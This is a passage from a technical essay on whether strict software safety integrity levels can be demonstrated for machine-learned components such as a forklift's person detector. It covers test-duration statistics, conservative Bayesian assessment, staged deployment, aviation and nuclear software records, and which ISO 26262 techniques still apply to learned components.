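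The private cover, $500 million per site since 2024, comes from a pool in which many insurers each take a share so that no single accident ruins any of them. If an accident costs more, every operator of a large US reactor has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. Liability stops there, and Congress would have to decide how to handle further damage. In many European countries, the state shares the largest losses more directly. Under the amended Paris Convention, in force since 2022, operators must be liable for at least €700 million, and countries that have joined its supplementary convention provide public funds that raise the total to €1.5 billion.

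Supporters of insurance can reasonably point out that the pools have covered reactors for decades, despite having few accidents to learn from. The shared contribution also gives each American operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others' plants. But the insurers' own layer is only about 3% of total American coverage, and a government regulator, not the insurers, decides how safe a reactor has to be before it may run.

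## The view that the highest levels cannot be demonstrated

Insurers, assessors and regulators have too little evidence at the strictest levels, which require failures to be very rare. Some engineers conclude that no one can demonstrate these levels for complex software before it goes into service, and that learned components make the problem worse. They accept that a very reliable detector could exist, but doubt that its makers could show that it was that reliable.

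Two papers made this case for conventional software in 1993. Both depend on how long a test has to run.

### How long a test has to run

Suppose that a detector has a constant rate of *λ* dangerous failures an hour. The chance that it gets through *T* hours without one is

chance of no failure = exp(−*λT*)

where exp is the exponential function. A tester wants to show that the rate is below a limit of *p* failures an hour, and sees no failures in *T* hours. This is good evidence only if a worse detector would probably have failed by then. The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means that a detector with a rate of *p* or more would pass at most 5% of the time. Setting exp(−*pT*) to 0.05 gives

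*T* = ln(20) ÷ *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

The forklift's limit is 10⁻⁶ an hour, so the test takes 3 million hours. If each truck works 3,000 hours a year, more than the 2,000 assumed so far, a fleet of 1,000 completes the test in one year.

| Limit per hour | Level | Failure-free hours | Time for 1,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 300,000 | About five weeks |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 million | 1 year |
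| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 30 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 300 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | Strict end of SIL 4 | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

The table uses the most lenient rate in each level's band, except in the last row. Braband and Schäbe's figure of 3 million hours for SIL 1 corresponds to the strictest rate in the SIL 1 band.

A single failure during the test raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. The test also rejects many good detectors. A detector exactly at the limit fails 19 times in 20, and one ten times better still fails about one time in four.

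The rule assumes that the software stays the same, that the test conditions match those of later use, and that someone notices every failure. All three assumptions are doubtful for the forklift. If the developers retrain the detector in the eleventh month, the count of test hours restarts from zero. A year in which hardly anyone carried a large box is weak evidence about a warehouse where many people do. If the detector misses a worker who then steps aside, there may be no record of the miss. If the fleet's owners notice only one miss in ten, the test needs 30 million hours instead of 3 million.

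### Why debugging and faster computers do not close the gap

Butler and Finelli made the argument for NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They use "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10⁻⁷ an hour. Their example is an aircraft system with a permitted failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of a system at that limit, running day and night, would take about 114,000 years on average to produce their first failure, and 10,000 copies would take 114 years.

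Developers fix faults as they find them, so one could try to extrapolate the resulting improvement in reliability instead of waiting. Butler and Finelli tested this idea on data from six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 repairs, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults. The shortest estimate for any of the six programs was 45,000 years.

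*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that fixing faults improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first and those that remain are rarer and harder to find. It cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that could make the program.

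Faster testing helps in some cases. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the system could meet the aviation target after about 16 months of testing. They set such systems aside because a flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

The forklift's detector is closer to the favourable case than a flight computer is. Its camera takes many pictures a second, but people step into the truck's path only once per 100 hours, so 3 million hours contain 30,000 encounters. At one second each, a computer could replay recordings of all of them in under nine hours, and the 3 million encounters for SIL 4 in about five weeks. Collecting 3 million different encounters that fairly represent the warehouse is harder, because the trucks would need 300 million hours to record them.

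Simulation could supply more encounters. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence then depends more on whether the test equipment is correct and whether the program that checks the results can be trusted. If that program also fails to recognise a person behind a load, it will mark the detector's miss as correct.

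### What a clean record says about the future

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what a failure-free period implies for someone with no previous opinion about the software. After *t*₀ hours without a failure,

chance of a further *t* hours without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, so an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion such hours beforehand. Any greater confidence has to come from a source other than the test. The two researchers examined the usual sources, including good development methods, mathematical proof and redundancy, and found that even a combination of them fell short of the strictest requirements.

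They did not consider the requirements themselves unreasonable. Even at a rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one failure. In 2011, they still considered their basic message valid, but denied having set a universal numerical limit. What engineers can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence they can collect. If engineers cannot demonstrate that a system meets a requirement, they wrote, society can use the system with limited confidence, do without it, or openly accept a less strict target at first.

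IEC 61508 contains the same tension. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating SIL 4 software, while another recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Ladkin's criticism of TR 5469

When developers of conventional software cannot test for long enough, they can at least analyse the code. Ladkin points out in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (2024) that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal structure is hard to analyse, as a trained network's usually is. Statistical methods could work in theory, but engineers disagree about whether to use them for safety-related software.

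Ladkin mainly criticizes how TR 5469 divides up an AI system. TR 5469 distinguishes a model, which holds the knowledge, from an algorithm, which uses the model to produce an output, and says that existing standards can often deal with the algorithm as they do with ordinary software. Ladkin compares this scheme with adaptive flight control, which NASA tested on a modified F-15 fighter. A neural network adjusted the aircraft's control commands so that the pilot could keep flying after the aircraft lost some control surfaces. The network was part of the controller, and a wrong command from the controller could cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the scheme does not fit such systems and that publishing TR 5469 will not adequately address their safety.

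The forklift fits the scheme better, because a short conventional program can convert the detector's output into a brake command. It is harder for engineers to argue, as Ladkin requires, that the model is accurate on the queries it will receive. He does not calculate test hours, but if no one can analyse the network's interior, most of the evidence for its accuracy has to come from testing.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

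The 3 ÷ *p* rule ignores everything engineers knew before the test, but Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor gives each possible failure rate a probability, and these probabilities form the prior. The assessor then updates them with the test results. But no one has evidence for a complete prior, so when a test produces no failures, details the assessor chose for convenience can determine the answer.

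Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely at City, University of London, requires much less. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor chooses a goal *ε* that is stricter than the limit *p* and states the probability *θ* that the system meets the goal. For the forklift, an assessor might be 90% sure that the detector has at most 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour, a hundredth of the rate SIL 2 allows. The method also uses a lowest conceivable failure rate, but this affects the result only if failures occur.

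Countless priors agree with that one statement. The method selects the prior that leaves the least confidence in the claim after the test. It places the whole 90% exactly at the goal, where a good detector is most likely to fail the test. It places the other 10% just above the limit, where an unacceptable detector is most likely to pass. After *n* hours without a failure,

confidence = *θ* exp(−*εn*) ÷ [*θ* exp(−*εn*) + (1 − *θ*) exp(−*pn*)]

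Before the test, the confidence is *θ*. Each failure-free hour then shrinks the term for the unacceptable detector faster than the term for the good one. The forklift's assessor moves from 90% to 95% confidence after about 755,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 trucks would complete in three months.

The same formula shows how a longer record tightens the claim. With 95% confidence and the same prior, the assessor can claim a rate below

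*ε* + 0.75 ÷ *n*

After 7.5 million hours, this is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. It never falls below the goal of 10⁻⁸, however long the trucks run, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower values.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the two-point prior is a cautious reading of the evidence and does not describe the assessor's actual opinion. An assessor can therefore use it without believing that only two failure rates are possible. The prior is cautious only for one particular claim. A different prior may be the least favourable for another claim, for example about the chance of operating for the next 1,000 hours without failure, so an assessor who changes the claim has to repeat the calculation.

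### A worked result for self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues ask how many miles self-driving cars must drive without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that they have such accidents no more often than human drivers. The American rate for human drivers was 1.09 per 100 million miles. An earlier study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the equivalent of the 3 ÷ *p* rule to get 275 million miles. Strigini (2021) calculates that 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance.

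In the Bayesian version, the goal is a car a hundred times safer than a human driver. The 10% and 90% rows are the study's own results, and the other two rows come from applying its formula.

| Confidence beforehand that the car meets the goal | Miles without a fatal accident |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who starts with even odds needs almost exactly as many miles as RAND calculated. One who starts 90% confident needs a quarter as many, and one who starts 95% confident needs none. The method prevents assessors from adding unjustified detail to their beliefs, but it can't show whether the 90% was justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from backing up the learned driving software with simple, non-learned safety systems that engineers can verify.

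Once accidents happen, the method requires many more miles than the classical calculation. An assessor who began with 90% confidence and then saw 43 fatal accidents would need about 79 billion miles to support a fatal accident rate 20% lower than human drivers', compared with 5 billion under the classical calculation.

Less demanding targets can be demonstrated. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give the example of vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. If the claim is at most one failure per 1,000 miles and the goal is one per 10,000, 90% prior confidence that the vehicles meet the goal reduces the test to fewer than 1,000 miles.

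### When a perfect record becomes suspicious

These calculations treat each hour or mile as an independent trial. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow the assessor to doubt this. In their example, an assessor is 75% sure that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, and wants to claim SIL 4, which allows one failure in 10,000 demands. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, confidence in the claim rises with every success. If the assessor gives some probability to successes coming in clusters, confidence rises at first and then falls, even though the system never fails.

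A perfect test record may mean that the system is very good or that the tests are all easy in the same way. A very good system with a small chance of failure would still fail eventually, so an extremely long perfect run favours the second explanation. For example, a million forklift encounters with upright workers in yellow vests might provide little more evidence than one such encounter. In some of Salako and Zhao's scenarios, a system with a few failures even warrants more confidence than one with none.

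If the system might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead of collapsing. The ceiling is about *θ* ÷ (*θ* + *φ*), where *θ* is now the probability that the system is faultless and *φ* is the probability that successes cluster. If *θ* is 70% and *φ* is 10%, the ceiling is about 88%. The researchers think a simple reactor protection system might be faultless, but they do not expect this of a self-driving car that depends on machine learning. The forklift's detector is like the car in this respect and should not be expected to be faultless either.

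### Staged deployment

A manufacturer has to put the trucks into service before it can collect millions of hours of real operation. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) formalises the cautious approach that developers of self-driving cars already use. A company starts with a few vehicles in limited conditions, so even a bad system has little opportunity to cause harm. If nothing goes wrong, it uses the record to calculate a conservative probability that a larger stage will also pass without an accident. It expands only as far as that probability remains acceptable.

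Suppose the forklifts have run for 100,000 hours without a miss, and the manufacturer wants to run them for another 100,000. For someone with no previous opinion, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a 50% chance of no miss in that time. With the 90% prior used above, the lowest chance consistent with the evidence is about 97%. It drops to about 92% for a further million hours, so smaller steps are safer.

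The first stage is the riskiest. Before any operation, the assessor can promise only about a 90% chance of completing 100,000 hours without a failure, because the remaining 10% could represent a very bad detector. The manufacturer can reduce the danger by keeping the brake under the laser scanner's control during this stage. The detector's misses then hurt no one, but they still count as failures if someone finds them in the recordings.

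Staging limits the harm while evidence accumulates, but it does not reduce the amount of evidence needed. It also depends on having a prior. Without one, a component that has run 100,000 hours without a miss has a one in 30 chance of reaching 3 million without one, so a plan that relies on the clean record alone will probably end with a miss.

### What earlier evidence is worth after retraining

Developers will usually want to improve the detector before the test is over. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old test record developers can keep. In their example, version A of a self-driving car has completed the 69 million miles it needed with a 90% prior. The assessor has confidence *φ* that version B is no more dangerous than version A.

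| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles that B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

If the assessor is 80% confident that version B is no worse than version A, version B needs more miles than version A did, despite version A's good record. The assessor starts with different beliefs about the two versions. There were direct reasons to think that version A met its strict goal. For version B, the only reason is the comparison with version A, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. Version A's miles can't reduce that doubt. Beyond a certain point they even increase it, because the better version A appears to be, the easier it is for version B to be worse.

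For the forklift, the same proportions mean that 1% doubt about a retrained detector requires about 200,000 failure-free hours, which 1,000 trucks would accumulate in less than four weeks. With 20% doubt, the requirement is almost 2 million hours, or nearly eight months for the same fleet.

Developers would probably struggle to justify the 99% confidence. Littlewood and Strigini describe how engineers of conventional systems build trust by redesigning one weak part at a time and testing it separately. Retraining, however, can change every weight in a network, so a detector that learns to recognise people carrying boxes may become worse at recognising people who crouch. Developers can check for this by rerunning old recordings, but a set large enough to support 99% confidence in the comparison might be large enough to test the new version directly.

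Frequent updates therefore limit the evidence a fleet can collect on each version. If developers retrain every three months and no earlier evidence carries over, 1,000 trucks run each version for a total of 750,000 hours. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, this supports a failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is enough for SIL 1 but not for SIL 2.

### Records that omit the type of failure

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) examines what happens when a record counts failures without describing them. Its example is a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can miss a danger or intervene needlessly. The paper compares an assessor who knows which error occurred each time with one who knows only the total number of errors. Both begin 90% sure that the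 monitor makes at most one error of either kind in about 9 billion decisions.

As long as no errors occur, both assessors need the same number of decisions to reach 95% confidence. Their conclusions diverge after the first error. If that error comes after about 900 billion correct decisions, the assessor with the incomplete record needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. The assessor who knows the type of error needs about 10 trillion, a thousand times as many.

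Even that figure assumes that the better-informed assessor can justify a minimum rate for each type of error, which the study sets at one in 10¹⁵ decisions. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the total error rate, no amount of further success restores confidence.

More information makes the assessor less confident because a good monitor might make almost only one kind of error. If nearly all of its rare errors are needless interventions, it would almost never miss a danger, so a single missed danger makes it much more likely that the monitor is bad. An assessor who knows only that "an error" occurred can't make this inference, and so remains more confident than the full record would justify. Salako and Muhammad's remedy is to repeat the calculation for every possible mix of errors and accept the lowest result.

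The thousandfold difference is a mathematical worst case that depends on the assumed minimum rates, not a measurement from real cars. The practical advice is still sound for the forklift, because a log that only counts braking errors would combine frequent needless stops with the rare cases where the truck missed a person. Someone also has to judge which stops were needless, and the recording does not directly show what would have happened if the truck had not braked. The study assumes that these judgements are correct.

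### What small and large fleets can show

The stronger the prior, the less operating experience is needed, and this trade-off can be calculated. The table assumes that a fleet runs for one year, at 3,000 hours per truck, with an unchanged detector and no misses. It shows how confident an assessor must be beforehand that the detector is a hundred times better than the level requires, to claim the level with 95% confidence at the end of the year.

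| Level | 10 trucks | 1,000 trucks | 100,000 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 93.4% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| SIL 2 | 94.9% | 49% | Almost 0% |
| SIL 3 | 95.0% | 93.4% | Almost 0% |
| SIL 4 | 95.0% | 94.9% | 49% |

Where the table shows 49% or less, the record also satisfies the 3 ÷ *p* rule, so statistical evidence alone is enough. In one year, ten trucks can't establish any level. A thousand trucks can establish SIL 2, and 100,000 can just reach SIL 4 if they all run the same detector and it misses no one in 3 million encounters. Few manufacturers of industrial machines have a fleet of that size, and those that do would have to put it into service before they had the evidence.

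Above these limits, the year of operation adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence. For a SIL 4 claim, the 1,000-truck fleet raises it from 94.9% to 95%, so nearly all of that confidence must come from other evidence.

A record of success with the same development method would not be enough. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, someone with no other information should put the probability that the next attempt succeeds at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). To reach 95%, the manufacturer would need 18 earlier detectors that all met the goal. For SIL 4, that goal is 10⁻¹⁰ failures an hour, and confirming it by operation alone would have taken 30 billion failure-free hours for each detector.

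In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good development practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that it has a particular failure rate. Their argument could support a very strict claim for a program simple enough to be faultless, such as the few lines that connect a laser scanner to a brake. It gives little support to such a claim for a person detector, which everyone expects to make some mistakes. A manufacturer who needs SIL 4 would therefore have to get most of the missing confidence from the conventional safeguard and accept its speed limit.

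## Whether stricter development leads to fewer dangerous failures

When a test cannot run long enough to show that a component meets a strict assurance level, confidence has to come largely from how carefully people built it. Software assurance levels depend on this idea. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) write that the car standard ISO 26262 rests on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. A graded scale makes the stronger assumption that each increase in rigour further reduces dangerous failures.

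### The link between correctness and failure rates

Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, calls this assumption a conundrum. DO-178B, the predecessor of the current aviation software standard, set objectives for reviewing, testing and documenting software. These objectives concern correctness, whereas regulators state tolerable failures as rates. The table shows both, using Rushby's figures and, for level D, the rate Pai used for minor failures.

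| Level | Objectives to meet | Tolerable rate of the failure the software could cause, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 10⁻⁹ |
| B | 65 | 10⁻⁷ |
| C | 57 | 10⁻⁵ |
| D | 28 | 10⁻³ |

The tolerable failure rate at level A is a hundredth of the rate at level B. Level A also requires developers to meet one more objective and to have someone else do more of the checks, but nothing in the standard explains why these requirements should make failures a hundred times rarer.

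Rushby's preferred answer comes from earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood. They treat the claim for safety-critical software as a claim of perfection, meaning that it will never suffer a safety failure however long it runs. No one can be certain of this, but more evidence of correctness can make it more probable. Then

chance of failure = chance that the program is imperfect × chance that an imperfect program fails

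Suppose an imperfect program would fail on one demand in 1,000. If level B work leaves a 10% chance that the program is imperfect, the expected failure rate is one in 10,000. If level A work reduces that chance to 1%, the expected rate is one in 100,000.

This reasoning does not apply to the forklift's person detector, which is practically certain to be imperfect at every level. Stricter development can therefore reduce dangerous failures only by lowering the detector's miss rate. Evidence has to show whether it does, and by how much.

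### Aircraft software in service

The best-known evidence on conventional software is the safety record of airliners. In *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, Daniels (2014) counted more than 22,000 certified jets in service and found no hull loss (destruction of an aircraft) in passenger service that anyone had attributed to software failure. He called the result "comforting and surprising" because no one had published statistics on whether the DO-178B standard worked.

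Daniels repeated the observation on a mailing list on 26 October 2018, three days before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash. Whether the two MAX crashes end the clean record depends on what counts as a software failure. MCAS acted as its designers had specified when it pushed the nose down, but it was responding to a false sensor reading. Daniels had already described the same pattern in most of the incidents that Ladkin collected, such as a Lufthansa A320's overrun of the runway in Warsaw, where the software followed requirements that were unsafe in circumstances no one had foreseen. DO-178B aims only to ensure that software meets its requirements, so by its own measure it succeeded in those cases.

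The safety record up to 2014 is also better than the levels require. According to Rushby, one way to derive the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is to assume that each aircraft has 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. If every condition occurred at that rate, 22,000 jets flying 3,000 hours a year would have between six and seven catastrophic failures a year. Software would not cause all of them, but the absence of any caused by software suggests that something besides the prescribed objectives was also keeping aircraft safe.

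Several things besides the standards could explain aviation's safety record. Rushby notes that few companies develop aircraft systems and that most have long experience and a culture of safety. Designs change slowly, and investigators study every accident. In *A small taste of what we're up against*, Martyn (2018) replied to Daniels that avionics companies have strong economic incentives to go far beyond the standards. Pilots also rescue aircraft from faulty automation. Daniels describes a flight in which a faulty air-data unit upset a Boeing 777, and the pilot disengaged the autopilot and landed normally. An automated forklift has no pilot, so it would have a worse safety record even if a standard worked equally well in both industries.

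A combined record for all airline software also cannot show whether level A software fails less often than level B. Daniels cites one direct comparison, Andy German's 2003 analysis of software for the C-130J military transport aircraft. Analysts used static analysis, which examines code without running it, and found no significant difference in anomaly rates between levels A and B. The programming language seemed to matter more. C had consistently high anomaly rates, while SPARK had the lowest, at one anomaly per 250 lines.

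In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), a mailing-list discussion, Daniels, who had worked on the analysis, cautioned against relying on this comparison. He explained that time pressure had forced his team to analyse the code before anyone had tested it. Much of the difference between levels A and B lies in testing, so the analysis could easily have missed the benefit of the stricter level. An anomaly in the code is also not necessarily dangerous.

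### Why a good record proves little

Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, organised a workshop in 2014 on how to test standards for safety-critical software. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they conclude that little is known about whether such standards work, or even what "work" means. Companies that rely on an untested standard are running an experiment, and the experiment is unlikely to give a clear result because nobody has planned which data to collect.

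A good safety record may not show that following a standard prevents dangerous failures. Careful developers might follow the standard but build safe systems because of their care rather than the standard. Many systems do not run long enough to reveal very rare failures. Standards change over the years, and some assessors are reportedly more lenient than others. A standard that worked for older systems might also work less well for those with more complex functions or more autonomy.

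Individual practices are hardly better tested. In *Standards and Reform*, Ladkin (2015) responded to a suggestion that standards should include only empirically verified procedures. He pointed out that this would exclude risk analysis, because he could not think of one system that had been developed both with and without it and then compared. He argued that a lack of experiments is no reason to abandon a sensible practice. Without them, however, developers have no figure for how much safety the practice adds.

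The workshop's participants suggested several ways a standard might work, some of which would carry over to machine learning better than others. A standard may act as a series of filters, each catching mistakes that others let through. It may also target particular mistakes that have caused trouble. Both mechanisms depend on the techniques used. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a ban on most backward jumps in a program, which might have prevented errors in low-level code but makes no sense in most modern languages.

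A standard may instead work by keeping incompetent companies out of the market, or by giving certifiers the power to refuse a bad design. Several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. If standards work this way, they could also help with learned components, since a manufacturer that might be refused a certificate has a reason to hire better people and collect better data. But these effects would not explain why failures should become ten times rarer with each level.

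### Digital controls in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants allow a comparison within one industry because they use digital controls both in safety systems, which must meet strict requirements, and in ordinary systems. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2026, summarises a study of events between 1987 and 2006. In that study, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body, evaluated 49 events in safety systems and 273 in other systems.

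In the safety systems, EPRI found no case in which a common cause had disabled a whole system, and software design was a minor contributor to the events. In the other systems, inadequate hardware and software designs were prominent causes, as expected if stricter development worked. But 27 of the 49 events in safety systems (55%) involved a defect present in more than one redundant channel, compared with 77 of the 273 events in other systems (28%). Part of that gap may exist because safety systems have more redundant channels in which a defect can repeat.

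The study counts events but not operating hours or demands, so the comparison cannot yield failure rates. Safety systems are also simpler and rarely have to act, so there are fewer chances to discover a defect in one. EPRI linked only one potential system-wide failure to software. The flaw was in an automatic self-test, which engineers add to make a system more dependable, and it could have blocked signals to start emergency cooling, although operators could have intervened.

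More recent figures show how reporting can distort a trend. Idaho National Laboratory found that digital systems accounted for 1.4% of the events that US plants reported to the NRC in 2016 and 5.6% in 2023. Digital events rose only from five to eight, while total reports fell from 364 to 144. Of the 43 digital events over the whole period, 20 involved software. The researchers searched for the events by keyword and may have missed some.

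The most favourable figure comes from *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an American industry association. It cites another EPRI study, of software platforms developed to SIL 3 under IEC 61508. EPRI found no evidence in more than 1.6 billion hours of operation that a software fault had disabled several copies at once. By the 3 ÷ *p* rule, this would support a rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ an hour for such failures, fifty times lower than the most lenient rate for SIL 3.

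NEI had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted regulators to let plants that used certified platforms stop considering such failures. NRC staff asked how the certifiers or investigators had determined that no common-cause failure had occurred. In its replies, NEI (2021) agreed to clarify that the research covered only the platforms, not the programs that plants would run on them. A consultancy, Nuclear Automation Engineering, objected that the history did not transfer to nuclear applications.

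Even taken at face value, the figure suggests only that SIL 3 platforms are very reliable. Without a comparison group, it cannot show whether SIL 2 platforms are worse. The evidence suggests that conventional software from industries with strict standards has mostly served well, but no one has measured what each level contributes.

### Which required techniques still apply

We can at least check how many of the prescribed techniques still make sense for learned components. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, reviewed the 75 software development techniques in the first edition of the standard. They assumed that developers would use machine learning only for individual units inside a conventionally programmed system, and classified the 34 techniques that apply to units.

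Some techniques, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, apply unchanged because they treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection also works, since testers can break connections in a network or change its weights at random. Other techniques need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers follow a program's logic step by step. They can't do this with a network's weights. About 40% of the unit techniques, or roughly 14, do not apply at all. One forbids using the same variable name for several purposes, and a trained model has no variable names in this sense.

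The standard highly recommends some techniques for certain levels. Those that carried over unchanged to machine-learned components were mostly for the lower levels. A stricter level therefore adds fewer usable techniques for a machine-learned component than for a conventional program, even though more severe hazards call for more of them.

In their 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki counted 83 methods and examined why so many fail. They identified two obstacles: the lack of a complete specification, and a model that people can't interpret. For each obstacle, they calculated the share of methods that remain usable, giving a highly recommended method twice the weight of a recommended one:

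share = Σ (*C* × *R*) ÷ Σ *R*

Here *C* is 1 if a method still applies and 0 if it does not. *R* is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. Verification methods check each design stage against the previous one, and testing methods run the software.

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but an interpretable model | 50% | 52% |
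| A specification, but an uninterpretable model | 26% | 97% |

The forklift's detector has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable model. A method that works without either must also work when only one is missing, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods can still be used. These shares barely differ between the four car safety levels. Stricter levels still require more verification and testing of a learned component than lenient ones, but at every level, about half or more of the intended methods cannot be used.

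The count measures how many techniques apply, not whether they prevent failures. Test coverage literally applies to a neural network, but Bezzecchi and colleagues pointed out that a single test can achieve 100%. A new technique could also replace several old ones. Salay and colleagues recommend that standards specify the intent of each technique and let developers choose a suitable way to achieve it.

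Finding a substitute that serves the same purposes as an existing technique is difficult because few standards explain why they require what they do. Rushby's example is the level A rule that tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome. Its obvious purpose is thorough testing, but because testers must derive the tests from the written requirements, the rule also forces developers to write very detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. A substitute rule for neural networks that only ensured thorough testing would lose the other two benefits. Daniels feared that developers who don't know why a standard works might drop something important, and replacing 14 techniques at once increases that risk.

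### How a model learns and what it learns

Replacing the missing techniques may not be enough. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that prescribed development methods assume engineers can determine what a system does by how they design and build it. That assumption is reasonable for a conventional braking program, but the design of a learned model determines only how it learns. Training then determines what it learns, so even a thorough design review does not adequately limit how the model can fail.

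Khlaaf still wants rigorous methods for the surrounding software and cites a case in which a coding error produced an invalid number and led to uncontrolled acceleration. She also wants these methods to cover where the data came from and how people processed it.

The argument is strongest against rigour in designing the network and its training program. It is weaker against rigour in preparing data, because developers who add pictures of box carriers are trying to influence what the detector learns. Much of ISO/PAS 8800 concerns data preparation. But the work grows quickly with each new condition. The road-sign example had 1,728 combinations of weather, light, obstruction and damage, and one more condition with four grades would raise this to 6,912. Salay and colleagues consider it unlikely that better training data alone can reduce errors enough to meet the higher car safety levels. They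 recommend adding fault tolerance, such as several different recognisers or a fixed set of safe actions.

Training also introduces variation that no development plan controls. Salay and colleagues explain that powerful models can usually fit the same data in many ways, and that repeating the training on that data can produce a different solution. Two such models may behave similarly but differ greatly in internal structure.

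An invented example shows why this matters for levels. One team trains the forklift's detector twice, with the same pictures, program and checks. Both versions miss one in 20,000 ordinary pedestrians, but the first misses one in 50 people carrying boxes, while the second misses one in 500.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate when 0.1% of people carry boxes | One in 14,000 | One in 19,000 |
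| Chance of no misses in 10,000 test encounters | 50% | 59% |
| Miss rate when 1% of people carry boxes | One in 4,000 | One in 14,000 |

The two versions perform almost identically on the test. After the warehouse changes its packing routine, the second still meets the SIL 2 limit, but the first exceeds it by a factor of two and a half. Both have the same development record, so an assessor who graded that record would have to give them the same level.

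Conventional programs also vary, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, but they could trace the failures to particular mistakes, and a stricter review could use that information next time. The forklift's developers would know only that one training run had turned out better than the other, and only if they had thought to test the system on people with boxes.

### Formal verification of neural networks

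Formal verification would avoid the problem of variation between training runs, because analysts apply it to the finished model. They state a property and prove that the network has it for every input in a defined set, including untested inputs. A proof of the right property would be stronger evidence than any number of successful trials.

The difficulty with a person detector is stating the right property, because the detector has no complete specification. Analysts can prove narrower properties. Salay and colleagues suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which developers could build into training or check afterwards. This would remove some false detections and the needless stops they cause, but it would not help the truck detect anyone it now misses. The stability certificates that the Alstom engineers propose for railways have a similar limit, because a stable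 detector can still be wrong.

The National Academies study found that the scale of large networks is a further obstacle. Khlaaf lists formal verification among the techniques that do not yet transfer to learned models.

Stricter development is more likely to prevent dangerous failures in a component whose correct output follows from known physics, such as a small network that estimates the forklift's stopping distance. Engineers can require that the estimate never be shorter than a physical minimum, then try to prove this for every permitted combination of speed and load. A successful proof would rule out a class of dangerous errors, as it can in a conventional program. Such components are also the easiest to replace with a formula.

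### A study of matched components

Direct evidence would require building comparable components to different levels and counting the failures. For conventional software, Daniels proposes having one team verify an existing open-source program to level D while another verifies the same program to level C and then does the extra work for levels B and A. Both teams would record how many defects each step found and how much effort it took. This experiment would be affordable, but defects found in development are only a rough guide to dangerous failures in service.

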